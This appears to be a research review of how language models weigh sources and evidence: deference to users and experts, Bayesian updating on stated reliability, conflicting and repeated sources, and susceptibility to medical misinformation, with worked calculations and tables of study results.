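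These models adopted the wrong option far more often when an apparently credible outside source backed it than when the user did, and somewhat more often for the user than for an acquaintance. The tool was among the most influential sources. For most of the models, a user's report of the tool's output had nearly as much effect as the output itself, even though the user could have misread or invented it.

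A tendency to please the user doesn't seem to explain the results. In some trials, the researchers told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had a similar effect either way, and separate checks showed that the models had understood who would read the answer.

The same paper shows that a model can favor the more credible source and still accept too many or too few suggestions. In a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Sonnet 5 therefore accepted many wrong suggestions, while Opus 5 rejected corrections it should have accepted.

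This result may reflect an easier test rather than progress since Learn2Discern. A phrase such as "peer-reviewed reference" indicates that the source is credible, whereas a model given only the name of a regional news site has to recall what it knows about that site. A model could handle the phrase well and still treat every newspaper alike. The two designs also measure different things, since a model can move a numerical answer part of the way toward the source's but can only adopt or reject a multiple-choice option. Running the Shapira models on the Learn2Discern sites would show whether the newer models have improved.

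### False medical claims in hospital notes and social media posts

A widely reported medical study, *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, February 2026), seems to show a large effect of the source. The researchers gave models real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation inserted, health myths collected from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. According to The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall, almost 47% in the hospital notes and 9% in the Reddit posts. Accounts of the study's size differ. The University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai, which led the work, gives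 nine models and more than a million prompts in its release *Can Medical AI Lie?*.

The gap between 47% and 9% can't be attributed to greater trust in hospitals than in Reddit, because the two settings contained different false claims. The Reddit claims were common myths, which had probably been debunked many times in the model's training data. The fabricated recommendations were new and appeared in otherwise genuine discharge notes. A model that judged each claim only by its plausibility, regardless of setting, could produce the same gap. To separate the effect of the setting from that of the claim, a tester would have to put the same myths into discharge notes and the same fabricated recommendations into Reddit posts.

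Another part of the study comes closer to that. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers posed each prompt once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, so that only the argument around the claim changed. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the results, reports that appeals to authority made them more likely to accept it. In one such prompt, the user claims to be a senior clinician who endorses the recommendation.

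The researchers count this as a weakness, and it may well be one, since anyone can type that sentence. But a senior clinician's endorsement is evidence about a medical claim, so models should be somewhat more willing to accept the claim if the user is telling the truth. Every prompt in the study contained misinformation, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored best. Pairing each false recommendation with a sound one, both endorsed by the same clinician, would show whether an endorsement makes models better at telling them apart or just more willing to agree.

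## Testing whether updates follow a stated reliability

Nobody knows exactly how much a model should update on a report from a named news site. If the prompt instead gives the source's reliability as a number, such as "correct 90% of the time", a tester can calculate the ideal update and measure how far the model's update is from it.

### The calculation for four options

On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time names the correct option with probability 0.9. If it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options when it errs, it names each of them with probability 0.1/3. The likelihood ratio for the option it names, against each rival, is therefore 0.9/(0.1/3) = 27. At 50% reliability the ratio is 3. At 20% it is 0.75, which counts slightly against the source's answer, because blind guessing would be right 25% of the time.

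Suppose a model is 95% sure of its own answer and divides the other 5% evenly among the remaining options, and the 90% source names one of those options. That option starts at 1.67%, and multiplying by 27 gives it a weight of 45, against 95 for the model's own answer. The model should keep its answer, but with much less confidence. If the model had been only 80% sure, the named option would have started at 6.67% and ended with a weight of 180 against 80, so the model should switch.

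| Stated reliability | Likelihood ratio | Model 95% sure: own answer / named answer afterwards | Model 80% sure: own answer / named answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 66% / 31% | 29% / 66% |
| 50% | 3 | 92% / 5% | 71% / 18% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 95% / 1% | 81% / 5% |

On these assumptions, the model should switch exactly when the source's reliability is higher than its own confidence, however many options there are. This rule fails when the model spreads its remaining probability unevenly over the other options. For example, a model that is 95% sure of its answer and puts all of the remaining 5% on the option the source names should still switch, since 5 × 27 is 135, which is more than 95.

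### An audit with three reliability levels

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested four models on 5,000 exam-style questions in English and four Indian languages. Some prompts included the sentence "A source that is correct N% of the time chose option X", where N was 20, 50 or 90 and X was always wrong. Other prompts attributed the same wrong option to a subject expert, a majority, a student or another AI assistant.

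Their main measure is an adoption rate. They first ask each question without a hint and keep only those the model answers correctly, so that errors it would have made anyway don't count. The rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model then switches to the wrong option given in the hint, leaving out responses with no readable answer.

| Model | Source right 20% | Source right 50% | Source right 90% | "A subject expert" |
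|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated reliability, and Claude responded mainly when it was 90%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B hardly responded, and the small differences between their three rates are well within the margin of error. In every model, the words "a subject expert" changed more answers than the 90% figure did, although the margins of error overlap for all but Claude. This larger effect would be justified only if an expert were right more than 90% of the time.

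The right adoption rate depends on how confident the model was, which the audit did not record, so the two flat rows may not be failures. The questions come from MMLU-Pro and its Indian-language version, which offer up to ten options. Suppose a model is certain of the answer to 40 questions in a hundred and guesses blindly among ten options on the other 60. It would get 46 right, six of them by luck, which matches GPT-5.4's accuracy. It should never give up the 40 answers it is certain of, but its confidence in the six lucky guesses is only 10%, so on those it should defer even to a source that is right 20% of the time. The ideal adoption rate is then 6/46, or 13%, at all three levels.

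Real models are presumably 30% or 70% sure on many questions, and on those the rate at which they follow the source should rise with its reliability. GPT-5.4's flat row is therefore still a little suspicious. Qwen3-32B's row is harder to defend, since following the 20% source that often would make sense only if the model was less than about 20% sure on more than a quarter of the questions it got right. Ravikiran and Vohra claim only that their results show the models respond to the stated number, not that the models defer too much or trust the source the right amount.

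Two gaps in the design matter for anyone who reuses it. The numbered hints always named a wrong option, so a model could do well by distrusting all of them, although the audit did include correct hints from the expert and the majority. The paper also doesn't report how often an irrelevant filler sentence moved a model to the same wrong option, so rates of 1% or 2% could be random variation.

### Adding the model's confidence

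Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude and read its confidence from the token probabilities. A second prompt then gave the answer of another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The other model was fictional, and the researchers chose its answers. Gemma's first answer stayed visible in some trials and was replaced by "xx" in others.

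Gemma switched more often for more accurate advisers, as it should, but far too readily. When its first answer was hidden and an adviser contradicted it, Gemma switched about half the time at a confidence of 0.77 for a 50% accurate adviser, 0.92 for a 60% adviser and 0.96 for a 70% adviser. Under the rule above, those thresholds would be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. On a two-option question, a 50% adviser is no better than chance, so its advice shouldn't change anything. On average, contradicting advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, and agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far.

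When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched on 39% of contradicted questions, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also made it overconfident by 21 points, even when the adviser's answer was blanked out. A tester could therefore judge Gemma stubborn or gullible depending on whether the test displayed its first answer. But after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, contradicting advice still had twice the effect it should have had. GPT-4o also gave contradicting advice too much weight.

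Merely mentioning an option may cause part of the excess. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models four-option questions with a suggested answer, ran each prompt hundreds of times, and measured how the log-odds of the answers shifted. Bayes' rule is additive in log-odds, so a source with reliability *r* should add log(3*r*/(1−*r*)) to the option it names, which is 3.3 at 90%, zero at 25% and negative below that. Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B moved substantially towards the named option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero.

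These models lowered an option's probability when the hint was "the answer is not (X)", but they didn't infer from a source's terrible record that they should do the same. For prior probabilities between 10% and 90%, a given source added roughly the same average amount to the log-odds, as a fixed likelihood ratio would in Bayesian updating. But the amount had little to do with how reliable the source was. A professor added somewhat more than a friend, and a friend about as much as a dog. These models are very small, and the problem may shrink with size, since the audit's figure for the much larger Gemma 4 was 1.3%.

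### Same answer now, different answers later

A model can give the right answer after a source's report and still revise it too little or too much when more evidence arrives. In their coin-toss experiments, Li and colleagues compared written-out tosses with summaries of them, and they also tested testimony. Each testimony prompt gives a source's report of the coin's probability of heads, along with how often checks found the source's past reports accurate (95% or 55% of the time).

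For an ideal observer, a record of tosses and a source's word yield differently to new tosses. Take two records of *n* tosses with different shares of heads, and let *w* be the number of tosses that the observer's starting view is worth (2 for someone with no preference). After *m* more tosses, the gap between the two predictions shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

retention = (w + n) / (w + n + m)

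After 16 new tosses, a record of 8 tosses keeps 10/26, or 38%, of its influence, while a record of 64 keeps 66/82, or 80%. These shares are the same whether or not the new tosses agree with the record.

Testimony can collapse. Suppose the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise uninformative, and reports that heads has probability *s*. If *k* of the next *m* tosses are heads, the chance that the source is right becomes

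rL / (rL + (1−r)B)

where L = s^k (1−s)^(m−k) is the probability of those tosses if the source is right, and B = k!(m−k)!/(m+1)! is their probability if every bias was equally likely beforehand. With *r* = 0.95, *s* = 0.75 and only 4 heads in 16 tosses, trust in the source falls from 95% to about 1%.

| What the observer starts with | Prediction of heads | After 4 heads in 16 | After 12 heads in 16 |
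|---|---|---|---|
| Record of 64 tosses, 48 heads | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| "0.75" from a source right 95% of the time | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| "0.75" from a source right 55% of the time | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

The first two rows start out the same to two decimal places, so a test that stopped there would not distinguish them.

Few models behaved like this observer. Of the six that Li and colleagues tested with both sources, only Qwen3-32B gave the less reliable source less weight at the start and moved away from that source's claim once the tosses contradicted it. After sixteen tosses, the 95% source's report kept 83% of its initial influence on the model, and the other source's report kept 45%. Qwen3-8B followed both sources equally at first but discounted the less reliable one faster, and their reports kept 77% and 30% of their influence. Llama-3.1-8B neither gave the less reliable source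 less weight at the start nor moved away from its claim later.

The wording of the question mattered about as much as the source. These results come from asking how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and with that wording Qwen3-32B gave a source's report as much weight as 77 new tosses. When the researchers asked instead for the probability of heads on the next toss, which should make no difference, the model gave the report as much weight as 5.5 new tosses.

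Two of the newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, did well on the simpler comparison, giving 64 past tosses about as much weight as 64 new ones whether the prompt listed the past tosses or summarised them. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as it gave the list.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) tests a case where the source is a description of a task. The model gets worked examples of the task and a description that is relevant with a stated probability. The examples are evidence about whether the description is relevant, so an ideal observer would adjust how much it relies on the description as it sees more of them. At a stated 50%, GPT-6 Sol, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning came close to averaging with fixed equal weights, as though the examples had no bearing on the description's relevance. This is a mistake only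 if the prompt specifies what the tasks look like when the description is irrelevant, because otherwise Bayes' rule gives no definite answer.

### Hearsay, and how the tester asks

Most text doesn't give a number for its reliability. Jhang's experiments introduced a fact either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that". Jhang took everyday scenes, such as a photograph's caption, paired each with a statement that might be true of it, and added one sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Each model gave its prior and posterior probabilities in separate conversations.

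All 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points for learned facts. The 13 that discounted hearsay moved 2 to 9 points less for it than for learned facts. There is no way to tell whether that discount is too small, because the prompt contains no information about who "someone" is, and Jhang makes no claim about the right size.

The direction of the individual updates is more troubling. Doubt about a speaker is a reason to update less, but hardly ever a reason to update in the opposite direction. Yet updates went the wrong way more often for hearsay than for learned facts, with the share rising from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2-7B.

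Jhang also varied how the models expressed their probabilities. When asked for one number, they often gave an extreme one. In three configurations, 25–42% of answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. Extreme answers interfere with a test of updating because a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher. When the prompt asked for five weighted estimates, which Jhang then averaged, the share of extreme answers fell to 4–14%.

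Along with this apparent improvement, the averages responded less to the evidence. The average movement fell from 18.6 points to 10.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 20.0 to 6.3 in OLMo-2-7B, but only from 25.3 to 22.8 in GPT-6.1 Sol. A tester who changed the answer format between two versions of a model could mistake the smaller movement for growing scepticism.

### Checking a model against its own likelihoods

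A tester can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with Bayes' rule even without a stated reliability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) takes all the quantities in the rule from token probabilities. One example measures the probability the model gives to "Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as someone's favourite author, the probability it gives to the remark "I prefer reading social observers" from a fan of each, and the probability it gives to each author after the remark. Under Bayes' rule, the first two measurements imply what the third should be.

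The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, in log-odds, between the updates a model's own likelihoods imply and the updates it actually makes. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 in the tabulated models and rose steadily with model size. But a correlation ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still score 1. The slope of actual against implied updates does reflect size. It was between 0.30 and 0.48, so these models typically moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied.

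This is the reverse of Gemma's overreaction to its adviser, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect. Imran and colleagues tested models of at most about 15 billion parameters that had not been trained as chat assistants, and the evidence was a passing remark, with no disagreement involved. They suspect that the low slope is related to the remarks being far less probable, as strings of words, than the authors' names. Together, the results don't support any general claim that language models update too much or too little.

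*BASIL* (2025) asks a chat model for its probability estimates and compares its stated posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two language models consistently stated posteriors below those implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods. The human participants stated posteriors that were too high or too low, depending on whether the question was about a man or a woman. A model can pass this check and still badly misjudge a source if it applies Bayes' rule correctly to an unreasonable likelihood.

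### Stated probability, token probability or repeated sampling

The result can depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next coin toss tracked a record of 64 tosses fairly closely (a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect) but barely changed with a source's report (0.01). The number of heads the model expected in a hundred tosses instead tracked the report and not the record. Using either method alone would have given a confident but misleading account of how the model treats testimony.

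Asking the model to state a probability works with any chatbot and requires only one short reply. However, the answers can be extreme, as Jhang found, and can change with the wording of the question. Stated probabilities also may not fully reflect the model's internal estimates. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, updates to models' internal estimates of their opponents followed Bayes' rule more closely than updates to their stated estimates.

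Token probabilities give a fine-grained reading from a single run, but they aren't available for many commercial models. Kumaran and colleagues could not get them for o1-preview, so they left it out of their comparison with the ideal observer. Raw probabilities also tend to be too extreme. To make Gemma's confidence match its accuracy, the researchers divided its raw scores by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities, which turns a raw 99% into 80%. If a source that is 90% reliable disagrees, a model that is 99% sure should keep its answer and one that is 80% sure should switch, so a tester who skips this step can mark a correct choice wrong or a wrong choice correct. If the model reasons first, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the final token reflects only that one line of reasoning.

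Repeated sampling avoids this because each run includes fresh reasoning, and the share of runs that end in each answer gives its probability. However, it can take many runs. In the opening example, the option that the source named had a prior of 1.67%. Fifty runs would probably produce it once or not at all, while the 500 runs that Guo and colleagues used for two of their models would produce it about eight times. They added half a count because an option that never appears would otherwise have log-odds of minus infinity. A model may also give the same wrong answer consistently, so the shares need checking against accuracy, just as token probabilities do.

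For a multiple-choice test of a model that reasons, repeated sampling is probably the best default. Also asking the model to state probabilities for the same questions takes little extra work and gives a second measurement. The tester should collect the prior and posterior answers by the same method but in separate conversations, so that the model doesn't see its first answer. The stated reliabilities should include one at chance level, where the ideal update is zero, and one below chance, where it is negative. In both cases, any movement towards the source's answer is an error. At each level, the source must also be right as often as its stated reliability implies.

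## Testing which source wins when sources disagree

When two texts make contradictory but equally plausible claims about a subject the model knows nothing about, it can judge them only by their sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) created this situation in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources. The models they tested consistently favoured some kinds of source over others, but not when a claim from a less favoured source appeared twice.

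### Invented facts from invented sources

The researchers took tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing dataset. They changed one entry at a time to an equally plausible value, such as a different date of birth, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables.

The researchers attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. The agencies and newspapers belong to fictional towns, so no model can have read about them. They then asked 13 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) which value was correct, and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

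The preference score for a source is the change that naming the sources makes:

preference = P(its answer, sources named) − P(its answer, no sources named)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything other than the source that favours an answer, such as many models' strong tendency to pick whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second. The researchers also show each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose that, with no sources named, a model gives the first table a probability of 80% and the second 20%. The researchers then attribute one table to a civil registry and the other to a social media user. If the registry's table comes first, its probability rises from 80% to 90%, and if it comes second, from 20% to 40%. The average change is 15 percentage points in favour of the registry, although the model would still choose the first table in both orders. A positive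 score therefore shows that the source had some influence, but not necessarily enough to change the answer.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then persons and social media users, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Rewording the instruction and changing the answer labels did not affect this overall order.

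All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

Schuster and colleagues describe these preferences without endorsing them. A civil registry is probably a better authority on a date of birth than a stranger on social media, but a private person may know more about her own marital status than a newspaper does. The test includes neither true values nor the sources' track records, so it can't show whether any preference is too strong or too weak.

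The source a model calls more credible is not always the one it favours in its answers. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models showed the same preference as in their answers, but more strongly, in 139 of 195 comparisons. In 38 comparisons, a significant preference reversed.

Models also seldom declined to choose. Another version of the test let them answer "Can't be answered", the only sensible response when neither table has a source. Without sources, eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half (59%). Naming the sources should make abstention less likely, because it gives models some basis for choosing. The probability of abstaining did fall to 46% in Qwen2.5 32B, but it rose from 46% to 56% in the 14B version.

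### When the weaker source repeats itself

To test the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. They measured how much each presentation changed the preference score compared with a baseline in which each source's claim appeared once.

| How the social media claim appears | What this adds | Average change |
|---|---|---|
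| Two identical tables from two users | A second user and repeated text | 33.9 points |
| One table that names two users | A second user only | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from one user | Repeated text only | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to favouring social media when the table appeared twice, even if the same user had supplied both copies. The models still favoured the government when a single table named two users.

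Under Bayes' rule, you multiply the likelihood ratios of independent reports, while a copy has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. Suppose there are two possible values, and the registry is right 90% of the time and each user 60%. The registry's ratio is then 9, and two independent users have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. It would take six independent users to outweigh the registry. A second user should therefore matter a little, and one user reposting the same table should have no effect, which is nearly the reverse of what the models did.

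The reversal in the last row is an error, but the one in the first row isn't necessarily one. A model that only slightly prefers government sources could reasonably change sides when a second user agrees with the first.

### Partly independent reports

Many real reports are only partly independent of each other. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that rely on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker evidence than two newspapers that did their own reporting.

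A short calculation shows how quickly the value of a second report falls. Suppose one newspaper has made a claim and another then makes the same claim. With probability *c* the second copied the first, and otherwise it reported independently and is right with probability *r*. On a question with two possible answers, the second report has this likelihood ratio:

(c + (1−c)r) / (c + (1−c)(1−r))

When *r* is 0.9, the ratio is 9 if copying is impossible, 4.8 if the chance of copying is 10%, and 1.7 if it is 50%. Even a 10% chance of copying should therefore nearly halve the value of the second report.

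*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several rules for combining such reports, including counting every report in full and removing duplicates, against the exact Bayesian answer at four levels of dependence. Keeping one report per origin prevents double counting but discards whatever the others add, such as the ratio of 1.7 in the example.

Models may count reports as separate evidence even when told that the reports share an origin. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2 and phi4 went by how many reports there were and ignored a note that the reports came from the same source. When "Unsure" was an option, phi4 and Gemini Pro chose it for a single report but switched to "True" when given copies of that report. A system that takes a weighted vote across sources has the same problem if it counts each copy as a separate source, however carefully it sets the weights.

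Copies have to be recognised before they can be removed from what the model reads. A detector based on similar wording caught none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests looking for agency credits, shared ownership, publication within hours of the original, and shared errors or quotations. AI agents can also be less independent than they look. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less information than three messages suggest.

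### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition. This instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original ranking of the sources.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to give the same answers with repetition as without it. A frozen copy of the original model served as the teacher, and a trainable copy as the student. If D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's, training minimises

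0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

In both terms, the teacher sees each table only once. The first term preserves the original source preferences, and the second penalises the student for any change that repetition causes. The training examples used newspapers and people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

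The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction was in conflicts between a government table and an unattributed one, where the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for government in those conflicts fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

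These results are averages over seven training runs of only one small model, and the researchers don't know whether the method works on more realistic documents. A model trained to disregard repeated text might also ignore real evidence, such as a second, independent newspaper report that gives the same figure in similar words. Before using such a model, a tester should check that it still responds to a second source known to be independent.

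### Past record, independence and time

When sources disagree, one may have a better record while the other has two independent observations behind it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues used 500 fictional cases to separate such cues. In one case, the question is whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and two observers give later reports. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight.

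The researchers changed one feature at a time and measured how much this shifted the share of choices for one answer. This table gives the results for six of the 13 models, in percentage points.

| Model | Swapping the records | Separate instead of shared evidence | Later instead of earlier event | Order in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
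| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |

The last two columns are the easiest to judge. A report about 08:00 is older than the trusted record from 10:00, so it should count for much less than a report about 12:00, and the order of paragraphs in the prompt should make no difference. GPT-6 Sol behaved almost exactly this way, but Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured whichever report came last.

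The first column is harder to interpret because these cases have no official right answer. A reader might reasonably assume the binder stayed where it was at 10:00, so swapping the records needn't reverse every choice. Evidence quality, which here meant whether a report fully identified the object, changed choices by 1 to 15 points.

GPT-6 Sol can respond to independence, despite its 0.7 for separate evidence in the first design. In another comparison, its choices changed by 42 points depending on whether two messengers passed on the same original record or two separate ones. The first design also varied the sources' track records, which changed its choices by 94 points and probably left little room for independence to affect them.

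Repeating a single report had much less effect here than in the test with tables. It changed choices by less than 5 points in eight of the 11 models with reported figures, but by 17 points in Claude Opus 4.7 and by 23 points in the opposite direction in GPT-6 Sol. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that Zhang and colleagues' prompts identify the original record behind each message. Another is that most of the models are newer.

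Some models could identify the source with the better record but made almost no use of that record, though their knowledge was less exact than it seemed. When two sources' records differed, Qwen3.5-27B identified the better one 99% of the time. When the records were equal, it never identified them as equal, and in a separate check it recalled both sources' exact scores only 54.5% of the time.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When the researchers restated the relevant facts just before the question, the effect of swapping the records in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. Organising the facts by source added nothing, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The same rule raised it from 18 to 65 points in Qwen3.6-27B and left it below 1 point in Qwen3.5-9B. The rule includes an instruction to consider each source's past reliability,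 so part of the gain may come from the models simply following that instruction. Researchers could test whether the rule also improves judgement by using cases where the source with the better record supports the wrong answer and the stronger evidence supports the right one.

### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether the word "expert" has a similar influence. They gave four models yes/no questions and added a line saying that one to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine advisers had all given it, and how often they were wrong without any advice.

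| Advice | Reading a passage | Multi-step reasoning | Moral judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine experts | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| Nine other language models | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| None (range across models) | 10–12% | 4–11% | 13–38% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. The last row matters because Bajaj and Tiganj count every such wrong answer as "harmful conformity", including those the tested models would have given anyway. On the reading questions, nine other language models added only about five points.

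Following the experts also probably wasn't a mistake, since nothing in the prompt showed that they were right only half the time. If nine independent experts were each right 70% of the time, their combined likelihood ratio would be (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,000. That should overturn an answer a model is 99.9% sure of, so by this standard the models followed the experts too rarely.

Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds changed on the reading questions. Nine mistaken experts changed them by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. Dividing each change by nine and converting the result to a probability gives the accuracy that would justify the change if the advisers were independent: 71% for each expert, 60% for each language model and 56% for each friend. These figures are rough because they rest on raw token probabilities.

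In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their own answer, but when they did, 81–95% of the changes were toward the human's answer if the human was an expert, compared with only 28–40% if the human was a friend.

Models may prefer human experts only when given no other information about them. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they saw how a human and an algorithm had performed and had to choose one to make the next prediction, they chose the algorithm more often, even though the two had performed equally well overall. This tendency was weakest when the task was predicting heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%.

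### Why real news sites had so little effect

In the Learn2Discern test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the reliability of real news sites made almost no difference to models' numerical answers. A source probably has more influence when the model has no prior answer of its own, but that can't fully explain why sources matter more in some tests than in others. Bajaj and Tiganj found that the word "expert" strongly affected answers to questions the models could mostly answer unaided. Their first experiment also presented only one kind of adviser at a time, so a source's label can influence a model even when it doesn't see two sources side by side.

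A more likely explanation, which may also account for Shapira and colleagues' results, is that the other prompts state credibility in words, such as "civil registry", "domain expert" or a record of seven correct reports out of eight, instead of relying on what the model recalls about a name. The sites in Learn2Discern are also all of one type, whereas Schuster and colleagues wrote circulation figures into the prompt when they compared newspapers with each other. Restating facts about the sources made some of Zhang and colleagues' models use those facts more. Asking models to rate a site before answering improved source discernment in Learn2Discern, and it may work in the same way.

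Schuster and colleagues' score detects any preference between sources, justified or not, while Learn2Discern gives credit only for preferences that match reliability ratings. A preference can also be consistent but small. Gemma-3-4B's original preference for government sources over social media was only 3.4 points, which would be hard to detect among numerical answers in different units.

Using real news sites' names in Schuster and colleagues' tables would help separate these explanations. If models still didn't favour the more reliable sites, the tester could add each site's accuracy record to the prompt. If models favoured those sites only after that change, it would suggest that the names were the problem.

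## Testing whether the quality of the evidence counts

When a text gives data or reasoning for its claim, a model can judge those as well as the source's name or record. To test whether it does, researchers keep the source the same and vary features of the text, such as how directly it addresses the question, how much of the argument it includes, or whether its statistics are possible.

### Relevance and rigour in early models

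In 2024, Wan and colleagues gave five models pairs of web paragraphs that argued for opposite answers to a question, without URLs or publication dates. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, showed each pair in both orders, and defined a paragraph's win rate as the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. In every model except GPT-4, win rate rose strongly with the paragraph's similarity to the question, as measured by a separate program. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference.

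The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the text in a neutral tone, either did not change the win rate or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question, and stated the question, raised the win rate substantially.

That opening line contains no evidence, so its effect is plainly a fault. The finding about references is less damning, because a language model wrote the edits, and a reference it added to a web page doesn't show that anyone had done the research. Some preference for relevant text is also reasonable, because a paragraph that addresses the question directly usually has a likelihood ratio further from 1. The models tested included LLaMA-2 and the first Claude Instant, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the editing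 method is still useful.

### Missing, mixed and badly reasoned evidence

Kim and colleagues took science questions that came with a correct explanation and damaged the explanation in various ways. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, using its self-reported confidence.

| What the model read | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| The full explanation | 94.3% | 84.1% |
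| About half of its sentences | 92.8% | 77.0% |
| The explanation plus negated versions of half its sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| The explanation for a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% |
| A guess or vague memory that gave the right answer | 83.5% | 85.4% |

Removing half of the explanation lowered the model's accuracy by 7 points but its confidence by only 1.5, so its confidence barely reflected what was missing. Adding contradictions changed neither figure much. Since accuracy held steady, the model's unchanged confidence was no less justified than before, even though contradictions might be expected to lower a reader's confidence.

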